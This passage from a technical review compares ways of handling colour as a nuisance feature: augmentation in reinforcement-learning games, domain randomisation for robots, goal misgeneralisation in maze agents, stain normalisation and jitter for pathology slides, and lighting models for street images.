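The agent trained with PPO alone failed about two times in three because of a change of scenery that didn't affect the game. Greyscale gave no improvement. Its standard deviation was 13 points, so the apparent drop below PPO alone may be noise. The unseen backgrounds included a seabed, grassland and outer space, which differ from the training desert in brightness and pattern as well as hue. Averaging the three colour channels doesn't remove the differences in brightness and pattern, which probably explains the result. The random layer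 varies local texture as well as colour, so it covers more of what changed.

Lee and colleagues also ran a larger test, training on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes. On 1,000 other levels with the remaining themes, the success rate was 58.7% with the random layer and 39.8% with cutout. The gap is smaller here, but the training data already varied considerably.

Another test used recordings of human play to check whether the network itself had become less sensitive to the background. For each frame of one recording, it found the frame with the most similar features in a recording with a different background, then searched back in the same way. The search returned to the original frame or a neighbouring one 67.8% of the time with the random layer and feature matching, compared with 18.9% with PPO alone and 17.7% with greyscale. The agent trained with the random layer and feature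 matching had therefore learned to represent similar moments similarly across backgrounds.

CoinRun tests unseen values of a nuisance feature. Lee and colleagues also tested a reversed correlation, using photographs of cats and dogs. The training set had bright dogs and dark cats, and the test set had dark dogs and bright cats. Standard training scored 40.3%, colour jitter 43.5%, greyscale 70.9% and the random layer 84.4%. Lee and colleagues describe the simpler methods as ineffective compared with theirs, but greyscale scored about 30 points more than standard training. This gain is surprising because greyscale keeps the difference between bright and dark. Perhaps the bright and dark animals also differed in hue, and the model relied heavily on hue under standard training.

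### Gold coins, silver coins and matching keys

Random colours should cause trouble when colour determines the right action. If the random layer gives gold and silver coins new colours at every iteration, an agent can still see that two coins differ but can't reliably tell from their colours which is gold. Lee and colleagues expected their method to fail in the extreme case where good and bad objects differ only in colour.

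In a milder test, researchers modified CoinRun so that the agent had to collect a gold coin and avoid a silver one. The agent trained with random colours learned the task and did much better than PPO alone on unseen backgrounds. But the level layout never changed, and the researchers suggest that the agent could use a coin's location instead of its colour. The test therefore shows that random colours do little harm when another cue is available. Swapping the two coins after training would have shown whether the agent had learned to tell gold from silver.

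Some tasks only require the agent to compare colours. In a puzzle from DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional game environments, the agent has to find coloured keys and open doors of the same colour. Lee and colleagues argue that their method suits this task because objects of the same colour still match after the random layer has changed them. The earlier task of saying whether two cards are the same colour has the same structure.

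Greyscale preserves matches too, but it can create false ones. A red key and a medium green door could look identical under the brightness formula above. The standard web colours gold and silver have brightnesses of 202 and 192, a small difference for an agent to detect in a shrunken image. Randomisation can do less damage than removal in these tasks because it hides each object's original colour but keeps most of the differences between colours within an image.

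In the CoinRun experiments, two small boxes in the upper-left corner of each frame show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed by their colour, so the network does not have to remember earlier frames. The random layer changes these boxes along with everything else. The agents still succeeded on the training level, so they either managed without exact speeds or worked them out from the altered colours. A designer who removed colour because the scenery was irrelevant might overlook the boxes.

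### Robots trained in simulation

A robot can practise far more often in a simulator than in a laboratory, but rendered images differ from camera images in texture and lighting. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues addressed this with a method called domain randomisation. They rendered scenes with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, varied the lights and the camera, and trained a network on the images to locate objects on a table. With enough variation in the simulator, a real image may look like another variant. The network was trained without real photographs, but it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them.

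This method changes the scene before rendering it, so the designer needs access to the simulator, but Lee and colleagues' random layer needs only the finished image. They compared the two on a DeepMind Lab maze task and on a simulated robot arm that lifts a block. The table gives average total reward in environments with unseen surfaces.

| Method | Maze: training environments | Maze: reward | Robot arm: training environments | Robot arm: reward |
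|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1 | 55.4 | 1 | 59.2 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 16 | 218.3 | 25 | 168.8 |
| Random layer | 1 | 358.2 | 1 | 356.8 |

Domain randomisation helped, but the random layer did better despite training in only one environment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to domain randomisation, because a simulator can generate far more textures than were used here. The 16 maze environments combined only four floors with four walls, and the 25 robot environments combined five table colours with five block colours. The robot results with domain randomisation also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 155.8.

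Robots can also use normalisation. In 2019, Stephen James and colleagues trained a network to translate randomly textured simulator images into one plain, "canonical" look. The same network then translated real camera images, so the arm's controller always received canonical images. Without any real training images, the robot grasped unfamiliar objects in 70% of attempts, nearly double the rate with domain randomisation. After further training on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded in 91%. The controller doesn't have to learn its task across thousands of different appearances, but if the translator misplaces an edge, the arm may miss the object.

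Depth images remove colour. Each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface, so paint and printed patterns don't appear. In 2017, Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues trained a grasping network called Dex-Net 2.0 on 6.7 million synthetic examples made from depth data. A real robot using it succeeded in 93% of grasps on eight objects with difficult shapes. Removing colour does little harm in this task because grasping depends mostly on shape, but a robot that had to pick only ripe tomatoes would rely heavily on colour. Replacing colour with depth reduces the nuisances overall but adds some new ones, because depth cameras make errors of their own, particularly on transparent or shiny surfaces.

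### Which games suit colour augmentation

Ko and Ok (2021), in *Time Matters in Using Data Augmentation for Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied which augmentation to use for each game. They used the Procgen benchmark, which automatically generates new levels for 16 games, including a version of CoinRun. They grouped the games by whether the view is centred on the player and whether object colours have an important meaning. They tested colour augmentation on seven games: Climber, CoinRun, Fruitbot, Heist, Jumper, Maze and Ninja. They did not use random colours in games where they judged that colour identifies objects. These games apparently included Bigfish, Chaser, Dodgeball and Plunder.

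The researchers based this grouping on what they knew about the games and did not test it by recolouring the games they had excluded. Such judgements can be hard. In Heist, for example, keys open locks of the same colour, so colour matters, but mainly for matching keys to locks, and random recolouring preserves those matches.

Ko and Ok trained agents on 200 levels with a single background, then tested them on the same levels with unseen backgrounds and on new levels with the original background. They applied each augmentation either throughout training or only afterwards. The table shows average scores over the seven games, relative to PPO without augmentation.

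| Augmentation | When applied | Training | Unseen backgrounds | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | During training | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Greyscale | After training | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | During training | 0.96 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| Colour jitter | After training | 0.98 | 1.48 | 0.88 |
| Random layer | During training | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Random layer | After training | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |

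Greyscale again helped least. However, Ko and Ok used it as an augmentation. They trained the network to respond to a grey image as it had responded to the coloured original, and the agent still received colour when it played. These scores therefore don't measure the effect of removing colour, which would make every image grey in both training and use. An agent trained to treat a blue desert and a grey desert alike won't necessarily treat a purple one the same way.

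The greyscale averages are also probably too low. For Jumper with unseen backgrounds, the greyscale results use a PPO baseline of 6.89, whereas the colour-jitter results give 3.3 for the same setting. The higher number matches PPO's score in a different setting, where the training levels had several backgrounds. With 3.3 as the baseline, the average rises from 1.13 to 1.23 for greyscale after training and from 0.97 to 1.05 for greyscale during training. The order of the three augmentations stays the same.

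Averages also hide large differences between games. Applied after training, the random layer raised the score on unseen backgrounds from 1.97 to 8.11 in Climber and from 6.48 to 8.92 in Maze. In Heist it raised the score from 5.18 to 8.15, whereas greyscale raised it only from 4.79 to 5.10. Greyscale may have helped less in Heist because it makes some keys and locks harder to match, although differences in texture could also explain the gap.

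All three augmentations lowered the average score on unseen levels. Those levels had the same background as the training levels, so the agent gained nothing from ignoring the background's colour. Part of the drop may come from the schedule, since agents trained with PPO alone played for 25 million steps, while those augmented afterwards played for 20 million before augmentation began. But agents augmented during training also played for 25 million steps, and they scored even lower than those augmented afterwards.

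### Why randomisation slows learning

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data by playing, whereas in supervised learning the dataset stays the same however badly the model performs early on. If random colours make the agent play worse, it reaches fewer of the later parts of a game and has less useful experience to learn from. It also has to learn to play the game and to ignore colour at the same time, and changes to the network that improve one can damage the other.

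Ko and Ok separated these tasks. Their method for use after training, called ExDA, keeps a fixed copy of the trained network and teaches the network to give the same answers when the colours change:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid o),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\phi(o))\big].$$

Here $o$ is an original image, $\phi(o)$ is its augmented version, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives the fixed copy's action probabilities, and $\pi_\theta$ gives those of the network in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much these probabilities differ. The training data also include original images so that the agent doesn't forget how to play the game with its original appearance. This phase uses 0.5 million steps of play. With the random layer, PPO and ExDA together took 7 hours on the researchers' hardware, whereas augmentation during training (InDA) took 18.

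The difference was greatest in Heist. The agent scored 5.15 on its training levels with the random layer during training, 8.72 with the layer introduced afterwards, and 9.00 with PPO alone. Adding real variety to the backgrounds also made learning harder. An agent trained by PPO on 15 backgrounds scored 6.53 on them, while an agent trained on one background and then augmented by ExDA scored 8.15 on the same 15.

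Augmenting during training sometimes works better than waiting until afterwards. When the training levels already had several backgrounds, colour jitter made the three games tested (Climber, Jumper and Ninja) easier to learn. Using it throughout training raised the average training score by 13% and the score on unseen backgrounds by 20%, compared with a 7% rise on unseen backgrounds when it was used only afterwards. The difference was larger in Bigfish with random cropping, which blanks out everything outside a randomly chosen rectangle. The score on unseen levels was 7.43 without cropping, 15.19 with cropping during training and 6.35 with cropping only afterwards. An agent that learns faster reaches situations that a slower one never meets, and later augmentation cannot provide that experience.

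Stopping the random colours early can also undo their benefit. Agents trained in Jumper with one background lost their tolerance of new backgrounds after the random colours stopped, because nothing in the remaining training rewarded it. Ko and Ok contrast this with supervised learning, where earlier work had found that augmentation near the start of training was enough. They advise using an augmentation throughout training if it speeds up learning in the training environments, and leaving it until the end if it helps only after training.

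It is hard to know beforehand which case applies, so they also built a procedure that tries several augmentations during training and favours whichever brings the most reward. In Heist it most often chose no augmentation, which suggested waiting until the end of training to augment. The procedure can detect only whether an augmentation helps training, so designers still have to rely on their own knowledge to judge whether the new environment will require it. The agents in these experiments were small networks trained from scratch, so the scores may not carry over to agents that start from large pretrained vision models.

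### Hidden clocks and irrelevant regions

An agent can also depend on a nuisance that isn't directly visible, such as the length of a level. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, train a network to estimate the value of a situation, which is the expected future reward with later rewards counting for less. Suppose two levels start with almost the same view and give a reward of 10 at the end, but one takes 100 steps to finish and the other takes 300. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 0.1%, a common setting in Procgen experiments, the starting values are $10 \times 0.999^{100} = 9.0$ and $10 \times 0.999^{300} = 7.4$. The best first move may be the same in both levels, but the network has to tell them apart to predict their values correctly, and it may do this by memorising the background or some other incidental detail. If the same internal features also determine the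 agent's actions, this detail can then affect how the agent plays on a new level.

Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus proposed a remedy called IDAAC in 2021. It uses separate networks for actions and values, so the pressure to memorise each level's length no longer acts directly on the features used to choose actions. The action network still learns to predict how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour, which depends less on level length. IDAAC also adds an adversarial penalty. A discriminator network uses the features of two frames from the same game to predict which came first, and training adjusts the features until these predictions are no better than chance. IDAAC achieved the best results on Procgen's unseen levels at the time.

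The penalty assumes that the order of frames is irrelevant to which action the agent should take. This is reasonable if an obstacle requires the same jump whether it appears near the start or the end of a level. It is less reasonable if the game has a time limit, or if the agent must remember that it has collected a key. Frames in which the agent holds the key usually come later than frames in which it doesn't, so a strong penalty on order could also suppress information about the key. Time is harder to remove than background colour because much else in a game changes with time.

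AttentionAgent, which Yujin Tang, Duong Nguyen and David Ha introduced in 2020, builds a restriction into the architecture instead. It divides each image into small overlapping patches, scores them for importance and keeps the ten with the highest scores. The part that chooses actions receives only the positions of these patches, not their contents, so colour can affect the action only by changing which patches are selected. In a car-racing game and a game based on *Doom*, the agent still played well after changes such as a recoloured track or a new floor texture. It had trouble when busy images replaced the grass beside the track, because patches away from the road could then receive the highest scores.

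### A goal recognised by one colour channel

In all these cases the designer knew which feature should determine the agent's behaviour, but the training data may not settle this. In 2022, Lauro Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem. Both yellow and the line shape had identified the goal perfectly in training, so neither added information once the other was known. By the measure used earlier, conditional mutual information, a designer could have removed either one without losing information about the goal in the training data.

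Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the agent preferred the gem by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and testing them on more than 10 million games. The simpler maze removed a flaw in the original comparison, where shrinking the image to 64×64 pixels had made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The new maze was always 5×5, with objects that stayed visible and pure colours in which red, green and blue were each fully on or off. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

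The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, though others still chose the gem. Most agents remained competent in both tests, so they differed in what they pursued rather than in how well they navigated.

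An agent's apparent preference for shape can come from a preference for one colour channel. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for high values in either the red or the green channel alone. If it uses green, a green line looks as much like the goal as a yellow one does.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured background with a black one and offered agents a red line and a green line. The agents divided roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. Those that chose the green line over the red one also tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line, and this relationship explained 56% of the variation between agents. Reliance on a single channel therefore accounts for much of the behaviour, but not all. One agent preferred the green line to the red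 line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape also mattered to it.

An agent trained on greyscale images could still learn to look for bright objects and choose the yellow gem over the red line. By the brightness formula used for Atari frames, the yellow line and the yellow gem both have a brightness of 226, while the red line has 76. If the designer wants the agent to seek lines, a better remedy is to give the line a new random colour and brightness in each training maze, so that only its shape stays the same. The original training randomised the background textures but never the colour of the goal.

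The effect of the random seed also makes such remedies harder to evaluate. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one remained highly competent while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained only a few agents would probably have missed this behaviour.

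## Tissue slides from new hospitals: colour that is partly nuisance and partly signal

A thin slice of tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories dye it before a pathologist looks for tumours under the microscope. The most common dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns the rest of the cell, connective tissue and muscle various shades of pink. Software that assists pathologists analyses scans of these slides, usually cut into small square patches. A typical task is to detect whether a patch contains tumour.

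Slide colours differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to the patient. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* lists staining protocols, reagent concentrations, scanners and tissue processing among the causes. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation*, add who made the dyes and how the laboratory stored them.

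But colour also helps with diagnosis. Cancer changes the shape, size and arrangement of nuclei, and the contrast between blue and pink makes nuclei easier to find. Greyscale conversion removes the hospital's shade of pink, but also the difference in hue between the two dyes. A more selective method would measure how much of each dye a pixel contains and treat the dyes separately.

### From pixel values to amounts of dye

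Each additional layer of dye absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so brightness falls exponentially with the amount of dye. Taking a logarithm turns this into a sum. For a colour channel with value $I$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, where 255 means that all the light passes through, the optical density is $-\ln(I/255)$. If a pixel contains $h$ units of haematoxylin and $e$ units of eosin, its three optical densities are

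$$\mathbf{d} = h\,\mathbf{v}_H + e\,\mathbf{v}_E,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_H$ and $\mathbf{v}_E$ list how strongly one unit of each dye absorbs red, green and blue light.

Suppose, in round numbers, that $\mathbf{v}_H = (0.6, 0.7, 0.3)$ and $\mathbf{v}_E = (0.1, 0.9, 0.1)$. A purple pixel with red, green and blue values of 133, 81 and 180 has optical densities of 0.65, 1.15 and 0.35. The red and green channels give the equations $0.6h + 0.1e = 0.65$ and $0.7h + 0.9e = 1.15$. The solution is $h = 1.0$ and $e = 0.5$, which also gives the correct optical density for blue, since $0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35$.

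In greyscale, a blue nucleus and a dense area of pink tissue would look almost the same. With the same numbers and the brightness formula used for Atari frames, a pixel with one unit of haematoxylin and no eosin has a brightness of 138, while a pixel with 1.3 units of eosin and no haematoxylin has a brightness of 139.

### Standard dye colours and random amounts

Normalisation recolours every slide as if one reference laboratory had stained it. Suppose a second hospital's haematoxylin absorbs more red light, with $\mathbf{v}_H = (0.8, 0.6, 0.2)$. Tissue with the same amounts of both dyes as before then gives a bluer pixel, with values of 109, 89 and 199. The software estimates the second hospital's dye colours from the slide, solves for $h$ and $e$, and recalculates the pixel with the reference colours, which restores the original values of 133, 81 and 180.

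This works only if the estimated dye colours are right. If the software used the first hospital's colours by mistake, it would calculate 1.4 units of haematoxylin and 0.07 of eosin from the red and green channels, instead of 1.0 and 0.5. A widely used method named after Marc Macenko plots the slide's pixels by optical density, where all mixtures of two dyes lie in one plane. It finds the plane that best fits the pixels and estimates the two dye colours within it.

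Stain jitter is a form of randomisation. It separates the dyes with a fixed matrix $M$, whose rows contain typical dye colours, and then changes the amounts at random:

$$S = -\ln(x)\,M^{-1}, \qquad x' = \exp\!\big[-(\alpha S + \beta)\,M\big].$$

Here $x$ is the pixel as a fraction of full brightness and $S$ holds the amounts of dye. The program draws $\alpha$ between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$, and $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The matrix also has a row for a third, brown dye, which makes it invertible. Ordinary haematoxylin and eosin slides don't contain that dye, so its component holds whatever colour the other two don't account for.

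Suppose the draws for haematoxylin are $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, those for eosin are $0.9$ and $-0.05$, and the third component stays at zero. The purple pixel then has 1.15 units of haematoxylin and 0.40 of eosin, and its colour becomes 123, 80 and 174. All pixels in the patch share the same draws, so its overall tint changes but the nuclei remain visible. Jitter can work with rough estimates of the dye colours, because it only has to produce a range of tints wide enough to include those of new hospitals. It also adds no work after training, whereas normalisation must process every new slide.

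### Greyscale, normalisation and jitter across nine laboratories

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared these approaches on four tasks: finding dividing cells in breast tissue, tumours in lymph nodes and epithelium in the prostate, and telling apart nine types of colorectal tissue. They trained networks only on slides from Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands and tested them on nine sets of slides with different staining. For each task, they trained five networks with each of 38 combinations of colour processing and augmentation, 760 networks in total.

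They measured performance by AUC, which for a two-class task is the probability that a network scores a random positive patch higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows averages over the nine test sets, calculated from their results. Each column also includes the augmentations in the columns to its left.

| Colour processing | Flips and rotations | Plus distortion, noise, blur, brightness and contrast | Plus light stain jitter |
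|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.949 |
| Greyscale | 0.863 | 0.939 | not tested |
| Macenko normalisation | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Normalisation by a neural network | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.946 |

Without colour processing or stain jitter, the networks failed badly at some hospitals. On lymph nodes from one hospital, the AUC was 0.177 even with random brightness and contrast augmentation, so the network usually scored healthy patches higher than tumour patches. It had probably learned a colour cue that was reversed at this hospital. Light stain jitter raised the AUC there to 0.968.

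Tellez and colleagues call the greyscale results mediocre and conclude that colour gave the other networks useful information. But they ranked methods by their average position on the test sets, which doesn't show how small the differences were. The best greyscale version came twelfth out of 38, yet its average AUC was only 0.010 below the winner's. It trailed the winner by at most 0.028 on any test set, on prostate tissue, and did slightly better than the winner on one set of lymph nodes. Greyscale is a crude method, but it worked fairly well for these tasks, though it may do worse where the diagnosis depends more directly on the dyes.

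The best combination used stain jitter without normalisation. The neural normaliser, which Tellez and colleagues had trained to restore the original colours of patches after drastic random recolouring, came close. Macenko normalisation did worse, and Tellez and colleagues suggest that such classical methods can hide useful features. Normalisation was also slow, taking between 22 and 218 minutes per whole slide depending on the method. Augmentation reduced performance on familiar slides by less than 1% on average.

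Tomar and colleagues found a similar order when they trained networks on slides from one hospital and tested them on four others, using Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch medical centres. Accuracy averaged 62.4% with flips alone, 73.3% with Macenko normalisation and 85.5% with ordinary colour jitter and blur. Adding normalisation to the jitter and blur lowered accuracy to 82.4%. The effect of normalisation depended heavily on the training hospital. It raised accuracy from 53.8% to 85.9% for one and lowered it from 65.9% to 62.4% for another.

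Tomar and colleagues' own method trains the network to produce similar internal features for a patch and for a black-and-white mask that marks only its nuclei. It reached 89.2% without colour jitter and 91.8% with it. The masks contain no colour, so this result, like the greyscale one, suggests that the shape and arrangement of nuclei carry most of the information needed to detect these tumours. But the method requires a reliable way to find the nuclei, and they used a separate segmentation network for that during training.

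### Stain jitter against general methods on Camelyon17

Gao and colleagues used Camelyon17 to compare stain jitter with methods that require no knowledge of staining. They trained networks on patches from three hospitals and tested them on patches from a new one. Half the patches from each hospital contained tumour, so recognising the hospital did not by itself help a network predict the label. But in the training hospitals, tumour and healthy patches differed in average colour, so a simple colour threshold could partly separate them. The same threshold can fail at a hospital that uses different dyes or a different scanner.

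The hospitals also differ in ways that matter for diagnosis. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage cancer. Stage affects the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes and correlates with other features of the tissue. A method that suppresses every difference between hospitals would therefore suppress some of the evidence of cancer.

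The table gives accuracy averaged over 20 training runs.

| Method | What it does | Training hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | Standard training | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| IRM | Seeks features whose relation to the label is stable | 88.0% | 62.4% |
| DANN | Penalises features that reveal the hospital | 86.1% | 64.5% |
| DeepCORAL | Matches feature statistics across hospitals | 92.3% | 62.3% |
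| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| MixUp | Blends pairs of images | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| LISA | Mixes images with the same label from different hospitals | 91.0% | 73.6% |
| RandAugment | Applies random standard image edits | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Stain jitter | Randomises the amounts of dye | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Stain jitter beat the best alternative by 15 points at the unseen hospital. IRM, DANN and DeepCORAL, which use the hospital labels to look for patterns that hold across hospitals, did no better than standard training. Stain jitter also scored highest at the training hospitals, possibly because slides vary in colour even within one hospital.

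Gao and colleagues used labelled slides from a fifth hospital to choose the strength of the jitter and when to stop training. They tuned every method with these slides, so the comparison is fair, but a designer without such slides might get lower accuracy.

Large-scale pretraining reduces the advantage of stain jitter. CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on pairs of images and captions, reached 96.0% accuracy at the unseen hospital when fine-tuned without the jitter and 97.1% with it, which is about a quarter fewer errors.

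*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general method can outperform augmentations designed for one dataset, including stain jitter. The method mixes each training image with one from a different hospital, combining both their pixels and the amplitudes of their spatial frequencies. The designer therefore doesn't need to study the dyes. However, training also uses unlabelled images from the new hospital, which give the method information about the shift that stain jitter doesn't use.

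### Backgrounds in camera traps and birdsong

In the other two datasets of Gao and colleagues, the nuisance is the background, which is harder to separate from useful information. For iWildCam, the wildlife photographs described earlier, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a training photograph with no animal in it. For the targeted version, they used only empty photographs from cameras that had recorded the same species. This roughly preserved the habitat, which is the useful part of the background.

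For birdsong, they made a new dataset, BirdCalls, with 4,897 five-second clips from 12 microphones in the north-eastern United States, Hawaii and the south-western Amazon. The network receives each clip as a spectrogram, an image of how loud each pitch is over time. The targeted augmentation pastes a bird's call onto a bird-free recording from the same region, then changes the spectrogram's colours to imitate different recording levels. This keeps regional sounds, such as those of particular insects, while varying the rest of the noise.

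The performance measure is macro F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one score for each species, then averages those scores so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Method | New cameras | New microphones |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| Best general augmentation | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasting onto backgrounds that preserve habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

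Preserving habitat added 1.8 points for the photographs and 4.1 for the recordings. To check that the rule for photographs preserved habitat, the researchers also tried pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, and the score was almost the same, at 36.7. With CLIP, the targeted version raised the score on new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5.

Colour jitter alone did not help with birdsong recorded on new microphones. The score was 26.1, against 27.8 without augmentation, a difference small enough to be random variation. On familiar microphones, the score rose from 70.0 to 73.8. Changing the colours of a spectrogram imitates a change in recording level but leaves the sounds of insects, wind and rain in place. Ordinary colour jitter worked well on tissue slides in the tests by Tomar and colleagues because colour was a large part of what changed between hospitals.

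Gao and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the new recordings were simply harder, by training a network on recordings from the new microphones. It scored 51.9 on other clips from those microphones, while a network trained on recordings from the original microphones scored 23.9 on the same clips.

### What the theory adds

The theory estimates how many hospitals or cameras a model needs to see. Gao and colleagues analyse a linear model in which each domain has $p$ attributes. Only $r$ of them bear on the label, as habitat does, and the rest are nuisances. The model has unlimited examples from $D$ training domains, and its excess error is how much worse it does on new domains than the best possible linear model. Write $K$ for the excess error of a model that ignores all features that vary between domains. Then:

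| Training | Excess error on new domains |
|---|---|
| No augmentation, with $D < p$ | At least $K(1 - D/p)$ |
| Randomising every feature that varies | Exactly $K$, however large $D$ is |
| Randomising only the nuisances | At most of order $\log D / D$, once $D$ is large enough relative to $r$ |

The simulations used 5 useful attributes and 500 nuisances. With 250 training domains, the first bound gives an excess error of at least 50% of $K$ for a model without augmentation, and the full form of the third bound gives at most about 3.4% of $K$ for the targeted model. The targeted model does better because it has only 5 attributes to learn about instead of 505. General augmentations such as flips don't reduce the 505, so with unlimited examples they leave the first bound unchanged.

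The guarantee for targeted augmentation doesn't cover Camelyon17, which has only three training hospitals, because the third bound requires about 29 domains even with a single useful attribute. The simulations suggest the benefit begins with fewer domains, though they use the same simplified linear setting. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total and few domains, even randomising everything that varied worked better than no augmentation. A designer who has slides from only a few hospitals and cannot separate nuisance from signal may therefore still benefit from removing both.

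### Pretrained models that recognise the hospital

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on unlabelled slides. It turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the user trains a small classifier on the embeddings. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* notes that only institutions with very large datasets and computing resources can train such models. Training one of them, UNI, required more than 100,000 slides and 32 graphics processors. Most users therefore cannot add stain jitter to the original training, but they can normalise their slides, correct the embeddings or fine-tune the model.

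Pretraining on slides from many hospitals might have made these corrections unnecessary, but de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found otherwise. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres and computed embeddings with ten public models. For each patch they found the 50 most similar embeddings and calculated

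$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}},$$

adding up each count over all patches. If an average patch had 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, this robustness index would be 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

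Information about the hospital in an embedding isn't necessarily harmful, since a classifier might ignore it, and some of it may reflect real differences between patients. De Jong and colleagues therefore studied a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When it chose the wrong cancer type, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance with five centres. Hospital information therefore contributed to errors, at least for this simple classifier.

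Larger evaluations have confirmed the problem. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. The journal version by Kömen and colleagues (2026) reports that models with a low robustness index tended to generalise less well. It also explains that large, varied training sets don't solve the problem because self-supervised pretraining captures any difference in the data, including technical ones. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that a new robustness measure ranked 20 models consistently across three benchmarks, so some models seem to be more robust than others in general.

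Stain correction removes only part of the hospital's signature. Kömen and colleagues found that stain normalisation and statistical corrections to the embeddings considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) notes that embeddings often retain information about the hospital after normalisation. A possible explanation is that fixation, slice thickness and the scanner also leave traces, which changing the dye colours doesn't affect.

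Normalisation can also disturb a model that is already robust to stain variation. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional normalisation shifted the embeddings of such models, which suggests that it changed more than colour. The paper's normaliser learns to undo random recolouring while preserving the shapes of cells and the content of the embeddings. It gave the highest accuracy at new hospitals among the normalisers tested and helped models that were sensitive to stain. However, the tests included only two foundation models and left out other learned normalisers such as StainGAN.

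Other researchers apply randomisation after pretraining. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small add-on to a foundation model with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in its features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) instead recommends fine-tuning on matched images of the same tissue, made with different stains or scanners. These images contain real technical variation, so the designer doesn't have to simulate it, but a laboratory has to restain or rescan slides to produce them.

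## Streets by day and by night: cancelling the lighting with a model of reflection

The light that a car's camera records from a surface depends on both the surface and the light falling on it. Software that labels roads, cars and pedestrians needs information about the surfaces, and the lighting is a nuisance that changes every evening. Greyscale conversion keeps brightness, so a street that darkens at dusk also darkens in the grey image. On tissue slides, a logarithm turned the absorption of two dyes into a sum, which software could then separate into each dye's contribution. A similar method can separate lighting from surfaces.

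### Brick and mortar under three lights

In the simplest model of an image, the value of colour channel $c$ at position $x$ is

$$I_c(x) = L_c(x)\,R_c(x),$$

where $L$ is the illumination and $R$ is the reflectance, the fraction of the light that the surface sends back. Suppose a brick reflects 40% of red light, 20% of green and 10% of blue, and the mortar beside it reflects 60% of each. The table gives their red, green and blue values under white light of strength 200, under the same light at half strength, and under a dim orange street lamp with strengths of 100, 60 and 20.

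| Light | Brick | Brick in greyscale | Brick, red ÷ green | Mortar | Mortar ÷ brick, by channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80, 40, 20 | 50 | 2 | 120, 120, 120 | 1.5, 3, 6 |
| White, half strength | 40, 20, 10 | 25 | 2 | 60, 60, 60 | 1.5, 3, 6 |
| Orange lamp | 40, 12, 2 | 19 | 3.3 | 60, 36, 12 | 1.5, 3, 6 |

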